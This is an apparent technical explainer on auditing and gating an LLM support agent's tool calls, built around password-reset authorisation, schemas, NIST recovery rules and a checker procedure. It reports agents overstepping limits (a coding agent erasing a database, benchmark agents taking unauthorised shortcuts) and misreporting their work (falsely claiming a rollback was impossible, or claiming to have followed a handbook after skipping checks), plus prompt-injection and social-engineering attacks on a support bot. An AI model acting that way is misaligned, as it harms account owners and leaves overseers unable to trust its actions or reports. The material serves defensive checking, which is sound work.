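# Checking whether an LLM agent's tool calls were authorised

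## How an agent issues a tool call and what the harness sees

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that a program connects to other software, so that some of its output has effects, such as sending a refund, changing a booking or resetting a customer's password. The agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. Many of these functions may be run only under certain conditions. For example, a support agent may reset a password only for someone who has shown that the account is theirs, and a reset without that proof is unauthorised even if nobody complains. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, reported on account thefts carried out through Meta's AI support bot.

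Deciding whether a tool call was authorised has to start from the record of the call, which the harness keeps. The harness is the program around the model that offers it tools, runs its calls and returns the results; the model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this split as a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and the shape of their inputs, the model chooses when to call them, and ordinary code carries them out.

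### One round of the loop

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, each with a schema that sets out its parameters and their types.
2. The model answers with a message for the user or with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness reads the name and arguments of each call and runs the matching function.
4. The harness sends the conversation to the model again, now with the calls and their results added.
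5. The model makes another call or writes its reply. The round repeats until no calls remain.

Take a support agent for an online service. It has four tools: `find_account(email)`, `send_code(account_id, destination)`, `check_code(account_id, code)` and `reset_password(account_id, verification_code, deliver_to)`. In the format that Anthropic's models use, the harness might describe the last of them like this:

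```json
{
  "name": "reset_password",
  "description": "Set a temporary password and send it to deliver_to. Use only after the customer has supplied a valid code.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": { "type": "string" },
      "verification_code": { "type": "string" },
      "deliver_to": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "deliver_to"],
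    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `name` tells a checker which part of the operator's policy to look up. The `description` is advice to the model, and no code enforces its second sentence. Under `properties` a checker finds the arguments it can expect to see, and under `required` those that every well-formed call must have. Here `verification_code` is missing from the required list, so a reset with no code at all fits the schema. (A developer might leave it optional because human staff use the same function after looking at someone's passport.)

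Making the code mandatory would be of limited help, because any string would satisfy the schema, even in strict mode. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that this mode restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema. Without it, the model may leave out a required field or send the string "2" where the function needs the number 2. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, strict mode also requires the developer to mark every field as required and let optional ones take the value `null`, so a checker can see `null` instead of a missing field when the customer never gave a code.

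A call to this tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_04",
  "name": "reset_password",
  "input": {
    "account_id": "A-1042",
    "verification_code": "739204",
    "deliver_to": "mara@example.com"
  }
}
```

The `id` ties the call to its result, which has the same value under `tool_use_id`. A checker needs that link because one response from the model can hold several calls. The `name` identifies this as a mutating call, one that changes something, whereas `find_account` only reads. The model proposed the account, code and address in `input`. The result may also include an `is_error` flag, described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, which distinguishes a reset that the function reported as done from one that failed. Other formats differ slightly. For example, OpenAI names the link `call_id` and puts the arguments in a JSON string, which a checker has to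 parse before comparing anything.

The tool-call list contains the calls in order, with their arguments and results. Suppose the operator's policy is to reset a password only after the customer has returned a code sent to the email address on file for that account, and to send the new password only to that address. The following list complies with this policy.

| | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_account(email="mara@example.com")` | `account_id: "A-1042"`, `email_on_file: "mara@example.com"` |
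| 2 | `send_code(account_id="A-1042", destination="mara@example.com")` | `sent: true` |
| 3 | `check_code(account_id="A-1042", code="739204")` | `valid: true` |
| 4 | `reset_password(account_id="A-1042", verification_code="739204", deliver_to="mara@example.com")` | `status: "reset"` |

Every call in the list uses the same account. The code went to the address on file, the reset used the code that had passed the check, and the password went to the same address as the code. Between the second and third calls, the customer typed six digits into a chat window. That message is in the transcript but not in the list of calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of a run, including the model's outputs and reasoning as well as its calls.

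### What the record leaves out

The harness sees that `check_code` returned `valid: true`, but not whether the function compared the digits with a stored code or returns true for any six digits because a developer forgot to remove a test setting. The same goes for `status: "reset"`. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The agent's own account deserves even less trust than a function's result. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

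The record also doesn't show who was typing. The harness labels a message as the user's because it arrived through the user's chat window. A thief who can read Mara's email would produce exactly the same four calls as Mara.

A tool call doesn't show whether the user supplied a value or the model guessed it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that a model asked about the weather, with no place given, might fill in "New York, NY", and that Anthropic's less capable models are more prone to this. If a harness returns an error about a missing parameter, Anthropic's models retry two or three times with the parameter filled in. This works when the user has already given the information somewhere, but otherwise the error can prompt the model to invent a value.

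A function can also receive an argument that the model never wrote. OpenAI advises developers to have their code pass in values it already has, such as an order number from an earlier menu, instead of making the model fill them in. This is good practice because the model can't get those values wrong, but it means a checker should read the arguments the function received as well as those in the model's output.

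All of this assumes that the call's arguments were logged. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, recommends recording each tool's name and each call's identifier, but makes arguments and results opt-in because they may contain sensitive data. An operator who accepts the defaults will have a log showing that `reset_password` ran at 14:02, but not the account, code or address involved, and later analysis cannot recover them.

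### Authentication and authorisation

An agent that has authenticated a user, by confirming who they are, must still check that the user is authorised to have the request carried out. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated shoppers and air travellers, and its retail policy treats these checks as separate steps. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reproduces the policy, which requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already given a user ID. The agent may then help only that customer and must refuse requests about anyone else, such as a request to cancel her brother's order.

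In the reset example, the code is evidence for authentication because it shows that the person typing can read mail at Mara's address. Under the policy, authentication is a condition of authorisation, but not the only one. If Mara passes the check but asks for the new password to go to an address the company has never seen, the reset is unauthorised even though she is authenticated.

Knowing an account number doesn't prove authorisation either. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools on other servers, makes this point about identifiers that a tool hands out, such as a shopping basket number. It calls each one "a name, not a capability" and says that a server with logins should check the caller's authorisation on every call. For a support agent, however, the caller may well be the harness, logged in with the company's own credentials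 for every customer. The check then succeeds for both Mara and the thief, unless the harness also tells the server which customer it has authenticated.

UT Austin's slides divide the decision about a request into four checks, and a request can pass any of them and fail the next. The same checks apply to the reset: whether the fields are present, whether account A-1042 exists, whether this actor may request this effect, and, where the policy requires human approval, whether a human approved exactly this effect.

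### Where the policy sits

The JSON above doesn't prevent a reset without a code. The code requirement appears in the description and the policy, and the policy often exists only as text in the system prompt. Yao and colleagues used the policy as the system prompt. The follow-up benchmark *τ²-Bench* (2025) puts the policy below an instruction to always follow it, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) uses the same template with every agent, changing only the policy text between domains. OpenAI also tells developers to use the system prompt to explain when to use each function and when not to.

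Companies keep these rules outside the function mainly for convenience. The same template can serve a shop and an airline, and a manager can change a rule without asking a programmer to edit the function. Most conditions also don't belong in a schema. A schema can require a string, but it can't check that the string is a code the company sent earlier to the address on file, because that depends on past events and the contents of a database. Companies also probably wrote many of the functions before they had the agent, for staff trained to check the conditions first.

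However, the condition holds only if the model applies it. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt in their airline tasks, gpt-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so that model had been using the rules. The success rate of gpt-3.5-turbo fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the rules had made almost no difference to it. Both models are long out of date, and their successors follow instructions far better and lapse less often, but the condition still depends on the model applying it.

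Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, give names to the two ways of building a tool. A policy-permissive tool runs any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy's conditions itself and returns an error if they fail. The reset could be either:

```python
# policy-permissive
def reset_password(account_id, deliver_to, verification_code=None):
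    if account_id not in accounts:
        return error("account not found")
    send(deliver_to, set_temporary_password(account_id))
    return {"status": "reset"}

# self-enforcing
def reset_password(account_id, deliver_to, verification_code=None):
    if account_id not in accounts:
        return error("account not found")
    if not code_is_valid(account_id, verification_code):
        return error("valid code required")
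    if deliver_to != accounts[account_id].email:
        return error("address not on file")
    send(deliver_to, set_temporary_password(account_id))
    return {"status": "reset"}
```

With the permissive version, a reset without a code returns the same `status: "reset"` as a proper one. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error. This figure covers wrong end states from any cause, so it is not a rate of policy violations. The self-enforcing version blocks the forbidden reset and leaves an error in the list for a checker to find.

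Real tools often enforce some conditions and leave others to the agent, so it makes more sense to ask whether each condition is enforced than to classify the whole tool. Without the two lines about `deliver_to`, the second function would still enforce the code but would send the password anywhere. Yao and colleagues deliberately built their tools this way. A payment method that isn't in the customer's profile produces an error, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

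A self-enforcing tool can also request missing information. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server may respond to a call by requesting more input, for instance through a form. The harness then repeats the call with the answers in a separate field, `inputResponses`. If the customer supplied a code this way, the code is in the record, but a checker that reads only the call's arguments will miss it.

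### Checking afterwards and checking before

A checker can read the record after the conversation ends. It can also step in between the second and third steps of the loop, after the model proposes a call and before the harness runs it.

Developers check tool calls afterwards when they test an agent on made-up cases (evaluation), and operators do so when they review real ones (audit). Anthropic sketches an evaluation for a refund in which the list of calls must contain a call to `verify_identity`, a call to `process_refund` for no more than $100, and a confirmation. Comparing the final database with the correct one is a common alternative, but it is a poor test of authorisation. Yao and colleagues, who score agents this way, point out that an agent can get full marks after issuing a return the customer never confirmed. In the extreme case of a password reset, the database looks the same whether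 or not the reset was authorised, and only the list of calls shows the difference.

Checking a call before it runs requires a gate, which is a rule the harness applies to allow or reject the call. The kind of gate that Reddy and colleagues tested reads the proposed call and the current state of the database, and gives the model a reason for any rejection. A gate has less information than an auditor because it can use only what has happened so far. Its mistakes also do more harm, since a wrong rejection locks out a customer, while a wrong audit verdict makes a statistic less accurate. But an audit detects a bad reset only after the thief has the account. A gate in the harness also works only for tools that the harness runs. Web search and a few other tools can run on the model provider's servers, and Anthropic notes that such a call has usually finished by the time the application sees it.

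The Model Context Protocol also recommends asking the user to confirm before sensitive operations. This guards against a model that misunderstood the request, but it doesn't help with a reset, because the person confirming is the one whose identity is in doubt.

The same coded rule can often both gate a call before it runs and audit it afterwards, provided it is given the same facts each time. Say Mara resets her password on Tuesday and changes her email address on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the gate compares `deliver_to` with her old address and allows the call. An audit on Friday that looks up the address on file finds the new one and wrongly flags the reset. UT Austin's slides recommend writing a receipt for every effect that records the conditions when the call ran, which would give an auditor the right address to compare.

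## Deciding what counts as an authorisation violation

An authorisation violation is a tool call that an agent issues when the policy's conditions for that call aren't all met. To detect one, a gate or an audit has to check the call and its arguments, the history before it, the state of the database at that moment, and who the agent is serving. The call alone isn't enough, because the model may have invented any code in it.

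A policy may also offer several ways to qualify. Mara's company might accept an emailed code, her old password or a supervisor's approval. If each of these is a route with its own conditions, the test is:

```text
violation(call, history, state, person) =
    the agent issued the call, and
    no route in the policy had all its conditions satisfied
    by (call, history, state, person)
```

Two published definitions don't treat the customer's identity as a separate input. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) defines a violation as a call that executes even though the user's request and the legitimate steps before it don't permit it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines authorisation as a function of the call, the policy and the agent's "passport", which lists the agent's identity, capabilities and limits. The function returns allow, deny or escalate, and always returns the same answer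 for the same inputs. Leaving out the customer's identity is reasonable for an assistant working for one logged-in person, but a support agent serves strangers, and whether its calls are authorised depends mostly on who the stranger is.

Whether a tool call is a violation always depends on the policy, so a careless policy can authorise password resets made with little checking. The identity checks that ServiceNow's *Password Reset verifications* (2024) lists for its customers include one that only requires the user to enter a user name. If the policy allows a reset on that basis, an agent that performs it has committed no violation, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the policy.

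### Five conditions for a reset

Suppose the emailed code is the only route the company offers. A reset is then authorised if all of these hold:

1. The agent's role may use `reset_password`.
2. The reset call contains a code.
3. The code matches one that the company issued for that account.
4. The code, and the new password or reset link, went to a contact already on file for the account.
5. The code passed its check before the reset, and at that point it was unexpired and unused.

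A reset can go wrong on any of them. A sales agent whose developer gave it every tool in the company may follow the whole procedure and still not be authorised to reset passwords. An agent may check Mara's code but leave it out of the reset, so nothing links the reset to the check. A thief can request a code for his own account, return the right digits, and ask the agent to reset Mara's account. Mara's code may be valid, but the new password may go to an address nobody has seen before. The agent may also reset the password before checking the code, or accept a code from last month.

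A checker can tell from the call whether it includes a code. To check the other conditions, it needs the harness's configuration (the agent's role), the database (issued codes, expiry times and addresses) and the history (the order of events).

The word "already" in the condition on addresses is important because an agent may be able to change an address during the conversation. In the Instagram thefts of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, attackers told the support assistant to change the email address on an account, and it sent a confirmation code and then a reset link to the attackers' address. If an agent will change the address for anyone who asks, the thief's address is on file by the time of the reset, and a check against the current address passes. The checker has to use the addresses from before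 the conversation, or the policy has to set conditions for changing an address that are as strict as those for a reset.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a somewhat different account. It states that the support tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate code path meant the requester's address was not checked against the one on the account. The system then sent the reset link to the unfamiliar address instead of rejecting the request. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225, and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Whether the model or the surrounding code was at fault affects the repair but not how the resets are classified, because on both accounts the links went to addresses that the owners had never registered.

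### What the NIST standard requires

Most of these conditions have a basis in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The volume on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, has a section on account recovery, meaning what happens when people lose the means to log in. A service may let account owners register recovery addresses, which can be postal, email, text or voice, and send a code of at least six random digits to one of them. The code stays valid for at most:

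- 10 minutes by text message or voice
- 24 hours by email
- 21 days by post within the contiguous United States, and 30 days by post elsewhere

NIST sets upper limits on how long a code stays valid, and companies often choose much shorter ones. ServiceNow's defaults are 10 minutes for an emailed code and 5 minutes for a texted one. A 30-minute-old code from Mara's inbox would be valid under NIST's limit but expired under ServiceNow's default, so a checker has to take the time limit from the operator's own policy.

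NIST also requires a service to send a confirmation code to any new recovery address, which becomes valid only after the account's owner returns the code. This step proves only that someone can read the new mailbox, and a thief could add his own mailbox and return the code. The rule therefore protects the account only if the service has already established that the person adding the address owns the account.

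The five conditions are stricter about single use than the standard's wording. NIST requires a service to cancel a saved recovery code (such as one the owner printed) once someone has used it, and to accept a code that links a new device to an account only once. Its rules for codes sent out on request set a time limit but don't restrict reuse. An operator should add that restriction, because otherwise anyone who opens the email later that day can reset the password again. The rule about where the new password goes is also the company's own, since NIST's recovery rules cover delivery of the code, not the password.

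The five conditions are too weak for accounts with two-factor login, and a company that applied them there would authorise resets that NIST's standard forbids. NIST accepts a single recovery code only when an account has single-factor login. If Mara has turned on two-factor login, the service must ask for two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus another means of login already linked to the account, or a repeat of the identity check from when she enrolled (if there was one).

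After any recovery, the service must also notify the owner. If the only other notification address on the account is the one that received the code, NIST also requires a letter to a postal address. The letter gives Mara some chance of learning about a thief who reads her email. Notification comes after the reset, so a missing notice breaches the standard but doesn't make the reset unauthorised.

### Errors that are not violations

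Agents make many mistakes with resets that a checker shouldn't count as violations. For example, a `reset_password` call with an account but no `deliver_to` is malformed and can't run. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic validity (the call fits the tool's schema) from semantic authorisation (the policy permits the operation and the information in it). A reset with no code fits the schema, but the policy doesn't permit it.

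An action can also be mistaken but permitted. Say Mara returns a valid code and asks for a new username, but the agent resets her password instead. The reset is still permitted because all five conditions hold. If the company wants to catch this too, it can add a condition that the customer confirmed the reset.

Refusing to help Mara after she has returned a valid code is poor service, but it isn't a violation, because the agent has made no call. A low violation rate can therefore mean that an agent does very little. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed just 26.9% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% and overstepped in 57.1%. Llama completed the task without overstepping in 25.1% of runs and Claude in 39.9%,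 while the much smaller Ministral-3-14B had the highest share, 62.7%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but any model's violation rate should be reported with its completion rate.

Finally, a reset without a code may be authorised by another route. NIST doesn't class replacing a forgotten password as account recovery if the user has logged in by other means, such as a security key. It also allows services to devise their own recovery methods, including interaction with a support agent, if they base them on a risk analysis and document them. If the policy lets a supervisor approve a reset after seeing Mara's passport, and the record shows that the supervisor approved this reset of this account, the missing code is not a violation. A checker that looks only for a code will flag it anyway. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that locks state-changing tools until their conditions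 are met, instructs its model to apply exactly the prerequisites that the policy states and add none, which is also good advice for people writing rules.

### Attempts that never took effect

Suppose the agent proposes a password reset without a code and a gate rejects it, so the password doesn't change. Researchers disagree about whether this was a violation.

Under the definition in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, an unauthorised call that is blocked before it reaches the tool is not a violation. The paper tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The defence stands between the agent and its tools, so a call it rejects counts as a success for the defence. The definition is less clear about tools that enforce authorisation themselves. By the formula, a call that such a tool refuses is a violation because it reached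 the tool, but it isn't a successful attack because it had no external effect.

Dong and colleagues count a violation as soon as the model has written the forbidden arguments, and treat execution as a separate event. In their main experiment, five models drafted a product offer using an invented customer's profile. The policy barred four details (age, gender, income and occupation) from the call, but most versions of the task had a memo pressing the model to include them. The models put at least one forbidden detail in the arguments in 60 of 120 sessions. The researchers captured every call locally and sent none, so under a definition that requires execution there were no violations. The same arguments would have disclosed personal details in half the sessions if they had been passed to a live tool with no gate to block them.

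Counting attempts as violations could lead developers to prefer agents that demand codes from everybody. An agent may not know whether a particular account needs a code, and calling a function that is built to reject bad requests is one way to find out. But an agent that relies on rejections is safe only if the tool rejects every request it should, and an operator may replace that tool with one that doesn't.

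The definition used here counts an unauthorised call as a violation once the agent issues it, even if the call fails. A checker should also record whether the call took effect. If the agent tries a reset without a code, gets an error, asks Mara for the code and then does the reset properly, the conversation contains one attempted violation and no executed ones. The attempted count is the better guide to how a model will behave with a different tool, and the executed count shows how many accounts someone may need to recover.

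### Skipped checks for customers who were entitled anyway

A near-miss is a call made without the required check whose outcome happened to be permitted. For example, a user named Mara asks for a password reset, and the agent sends the new password to her own inbox without first asking for a verification code. One can argue that this counts as a violation because the agent had not verified her identity and would have done the same for someone impersonating her, even though the right person got the right result.

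Much of this dispute depends on how the operator worded the policy. If it reads "reset passwords only for the account's owner", the agent complied by luck. If it reads "reset a password only after the customer has returned a code", the agent violated it, because the check is itself the condition. Some conditions can be met without a check. An $80 refund, for example, is under a $100 limit even if the agent never checked the amount. But a support agent can't look up whether a customer owns an account, so operators have to specify a procedure instead, and skipping that procedure is a violation.

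Near-misses can be hard to tell from thefts afterwards, as Meta's figures show. Meta told Nebraska that 37 users there were potentially affected, and called this an upper bound because the real owners may have accessed some of the accounts. Sending a link to an unregistered address breaks the condition on addresses, whoever opened the link.

It makes more sense to count only the conditions that a policy attaches to a particular call than to count every skipped step equally. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for procedural violations in conversations that had earned perfect scores on *τ²-Bench*. The violations it describes include writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which occurred in 128 of 140 Claude conversations, and doing arithmetic without the calculator tool, which occurred 11 times. Both break the benchmark's rules, but neither gave a customer something they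 weren't entitled to. A total that combines them with skipped identity checks is a poor measure of authorisation violations.

The agent's own summary is also not enough to establish whether it skipped a check. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long sets of instructions, found that agents sometimes omitted a required check and carried on as if it had passed. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

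### Authority that the user claims

*PolicyGuide* requires prerequisites to rest on facts that a tool has confirmed, plus the user's own consent where the policy asks for it. Mara's word is enough to establish that she consents to a password reset, because only she can say whether she wants one. "I'm Mara" and "your manager has already approved this" are claims of fact, and they don't satisfy a condition until something in the company's systems confirms them. The six-digit code a customer types is also just a claim until `check_code` confirms that it matches the code the company sent.

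Some researchers give much more weight to what the user says. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives an agent's permissions for each task from the user's request and the operator's rules, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* likewise treats the request as the source of all authority. This works well against planted text. If Mara asks an assistant to pay the company named on a bill, and a stranger's email tells it to pay another account, her request settles which payment is authorised. But both papers assume that the request is genuine, and *ToolFence* states that the user is authenticated. In the reset, the person making the request may be the attacker.

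A claim of authority can also sway a model that has been told to ignore it. In the strictest version of Dong and colleagues' experiment, the policy named the forbidden details and stated that it took precedence over memos and claimed authority. In some sessions, the memo attributed an override to a compliance lead. Forbidden details still appeared in 8 of 30 sessions under that policy. All eight came from the three Claude models, now superseded, and none from the two DeepSeek models, but six sessions per model are too few to rank the models. The claims came from a memo, so the result is only indirect evidence of what customers can persuade an agent to do.

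### The confused deputy

An agent's permission to reset passwords does not settle whether a particular reset was authorised. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates why with a case from about eleven years before the paper. Tymshare, a computer-sharing company, had a compiler, a program that translates code, which customers could run. The company let the compiler write to its own directory to record usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

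The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. The compiler acted for both the customer and the company, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. He noted that the code was correct when its developers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler permission to write to the directory.

A support agent that uses the company's own credentials for every customer is in the same position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a valid credential doesn't settle whether a specific action is authorised, because that also depends on whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task and within what limits. The agent's role is therefore only the first of the five conditions.

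Tymshare first tried letting the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, so that a request to write to the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. That remedy doesn't carry over directly to a reset, because a locked-out customer has no working permissions on the account, and an agent limited to the customer's authority couldn't help. The agent has to use the company's authority for customers who meet the company's conditions, so the definition has to include what this customer has proved.

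Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a thing and carry permission to use it. A single-use reset token that the company ties to one account and one address is much closer to a capability than an account number is, because a thief couldn't redirect the token by typing a different name.

### How other definitions treat the reset

Many definitions in use are narrower than the five conditions or were designed for a different threat. DeepEval, a software package for testing agents, has a *Tool Permission* metric that compares the names of the tools an agent called with a list of allowed names, a list of forbidden names, or both. The score is the number of authorised calls divided by the total. The metric needs no model and always gives the same answer, but it tests only the condition on the agent's role. A support agent that handles resets must have `reset_password`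 on its allowed list, so a conversation in which a thief gets a reset without a code scores a perfect 1. A conversation with no calls also scores 1.

Cao and colleagues compare the arguments of tool calls as well as their names. Each test case has a list of forbidden calls, and an agent has overstepped if a call's name and some of its arguments match an entry. This can catch a password sent to a particular wrong address. It can't single out a reset made without a code, because a match depends on arguments that are present, so the list would have to forbid every reset in that scenario. Their boundaries also go beyond written policy to include implicit professional norms, so an agent that read Mara's private messages while handling a proper reset could count as overstepping. Their overstepping rates, 43% to 61% for the most capable models they tested, are therefore not rates of policy violation,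 and they also come from tasks that all contain a temptation.

Other definitions count a call as authorised if it serves the user's task. *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to summarise the task from the conversation and another to decide from the requested tool's name and description whether it suits that task. A thief's request for a password reset would pass, because `reset_password` suits the task. The paper adds five fixed checks that the application hasn't tampered with anything, for example by altering an argument between the model and the tool. The thief's reset would pass these too, because the application relays the call unchanged.

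Li and colleagues also check where each sensitive argument came from. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, their method cut the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell by two percentage points. In the reset example, the method should stop planted text from redirecting Mara's new password. It would not stop a thief who types his own address, unless the operator adds a rule about codes.

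The table applies these definitions to three resets. In the first, a thief asks to reset Mara's account, giving his own address but no code. In the second, Mara returns a valid code, but planted text leads the agent to send the password to a thief. In the third, Mara returns a valid code and asks for a new username, but the agent resets her password.

| Definition | Thief without a code | Redirected password | Wrong action for Mara |
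|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool names (DeepEval) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Listed forbidden calls (Cao and colleagues) | Violation only if listed | Violation only if listed | Violation only if listed |
| Tool suits the task (El Helou and colleagues) | Allowed | Allowed | Probably a violation |
| User's request and source of arguments (Li and colleagues) | Allowed if the harness treats the thief as authenticated | Violation | Probably a violation |
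| The five conditions | Violation | Violation | Allowed |

The five conditions catch the redirected password without knowledge of the planted text, because the address isn't on file. They would miss an attack that used only addresses on file, such as planted text that makes the agent reset Mara's password when she has returned a code for some other purpose. Testing whether a call serves the user's task can catch that, but a model has to interpret what she wanted and may get it wrong. There is reason to use both kinds of test on an agent that serves strangers and also reads text from outside the company.

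## Checking the tool-call list for a missing parameter

Two of the five conditions for a reset are easy to test. The agent's role must be allowed to use `reset_password`, and the call must contain a code. A checker can test both by comparing the tool-call list with two short tables that the operator draws up from the policy. It doesn't need a model or access to the customer database.

The `PROTECTED` table pairs each protected tool with the parameters that the policy requires in a call to it. For Mara's company it has one entry, `reset_password` with `verification_code`. The `ALLOWED` table lists the tools that each agent's role may use. Generating these tables from the harness's configuration would defeat the check. The schema makes the code optional, so a `PROTECTED` table copied from it would omit `verification_code`, and an `ALLOWED` table copied from the tools each agent has would include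 any tool that a developer gave it by mistake.

```text
for position, call in numbered(tool_call_list):
    if call.name not in PROTECTED:
        continue
    outcome = "succeeded", "failed" or "unknown", from the result with call.id
    if call.name not in ALLOWED[call.agent]:
        record(position, "role may not use this tool", outcome)
    args = parse(call.arguments)
    if args is not an object:
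        record(position, "cannot read arguments", outcome)
        continue
    for p in PROTECTED[call.name]:
        if p not in args:               record(position, p + " missing", outcome)
        else if args[p] is null:        record(position, p + " null", outcome)
        else if trim(args[p]) is "":    record(position, p + " empty", outcome)
        else if placeholder(args[p]):   record(position, p + " placeholder", outcome)
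```

The call's position in the list lets a reviewer find it and lets later checks compare it with earlier calls. The outcome separates attempted violations from executed ones, but it takes some work to find because not every format has an error flag. OpenAI lets the developer return a tool's result as JSON, an error code or plain text, so the operator has to define what counts as a failure for each tool. A record of unreadable arguments means that a person needs to look at the call, but it doesn't count as a violation.

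### Eight calls

Suppose the support agent's log for one morning contains the eight calls below, besides the calls that found accounts and sent codes. Every reset also had a `deliver_to` address. The function is the policy-permissive version shown earlier, which returns an error only if the account doesn't exist. The naive test flags a reset if its arguments have no `verification_code` field.

| | Call | Result | Naive test | Careful test |
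|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reset_password(account_id="A-1042")` | reset | Flag | Missing, succeeded |
| 2 | `reset_password(account_id="A-2210", verification_code=null)` | reset | Pass | Null, succeeded |
| 3 | `reset_password(account_id="A-2387", verification_code="")` | reset | Pass | Empty, succeeded |
| 4 | `reset_password(account_id="A-3051", verification_code="N/A")` | reset | Pass | Placeholder, succeeded |
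| 5 | `reset_password(account_id="A-409")` | error: account not found | Flag | Missing, failed |
| 6 | `reset_password(account_id="A-4093", verification_code="123456")` | reset | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | `check_code(account_id="A-5120", code="739204")` | valid | Not tested | Not tested |
| 8 | `reset_password(account_id="A-5120", verification_code="739204")` | reset | Pass | Pass |

The naive test finds two violations. It misses three resets that went through without a code, and it counts a failed attempt the same as a changed password. The careful test finds five violations, four of which were executed.

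In call 5 the agent tried to reset a password with the wrong account number and no code, and in call 6 it tried again with the right number and a code. A checker that skipped failed calls would miss the attempt without a code. Call 6 passes both tests, but the code "123456" looks invented and no `check_code` call came before it, and only the later conditions can catch these problems.

Python programmers often write `if not args.get("verification_code")`, which catches a missing field, a null and an empty string but lets "N/A" through. The `placeholder` test could use a list of words such as "N/A", "none" and "pending", but nobody can list every word that a model might write. If the company's codes always have six digits, flagging anything else is safer. The checker should first remove spaces and hyphens, so that it doesn't flag a code that a customer typed as "739 204". It should also check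 for codes stored as numbers, because 039204 becomes 39204, which has only five digits.

### Logs that hide the parameter

The procedure can fail silently if the log doesn't have the form it expects. A log may store any provider's arguments as text, as OpenAI's format does. In Python, the test `"verification_code" in arguments` looks for a field if the checker has parsed the arguments, but for a substring if it hasn't. In unparsed text, a reset with no code passes if its attached note reads "customer has no verification_code". Some logging systems encode the text a second time, so the checker has to keep parsing until it gets an object.

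Renaming a tool can disable the check completely. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to put the service's name in front of each tool's name, and OpenAI lets them group tools into namespaces. If a developer changes `reset_password` to `accounts_reset_password`, the checker selects no calls and reports no violations, the same result it would give for an agent that never broke the rules. To guard against this, the operator can classify every tool as protected or unprotected and have the checker report any unclassified name. This also covers tools that a model loads partway through a conversation using OpenAI's tool search. The operator can also compare the number of calls examined with the account database. If the database shows 400 password changes this month and the checker examined none, the check is broken.

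Anthropic also recommends merging related operations into one tool with an `action` parameter. A reset might then appear as `manage_account(action="reset_password", account_id="A-1042")`, so the operator has to protect the combination of tool and action. The checker should ignore case when comparing actions, because Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that a value from a fixed list can come back with different capitalisation, even in strict mode.

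Other wrapper tools carry the real call inside an argument. One tool might send any request to the company's servers, with the details of the reset in a `body` field, and another might take a list of calls to run as a batch. The checker has to extract each inner call and apply the procedure to it, which isn't always possible. OpenAI's custom tools accept free text, such as a Python program, which can build a request in ways that no checker would recognise from the text. For such tools, the account service's log is a better record, because the service receives the finished request.

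When a model makes several calls in one response, a checker written for single calls may read only the first. OpenAI tells developers to assume there are several. The results can also arrive in a different order from the calls, so a checker that ignores their identifiers could mark a failed reset as successful. The checker also needs to record which response each call came from, to establish whether the model requested the reset before it received the result of `check_code`.

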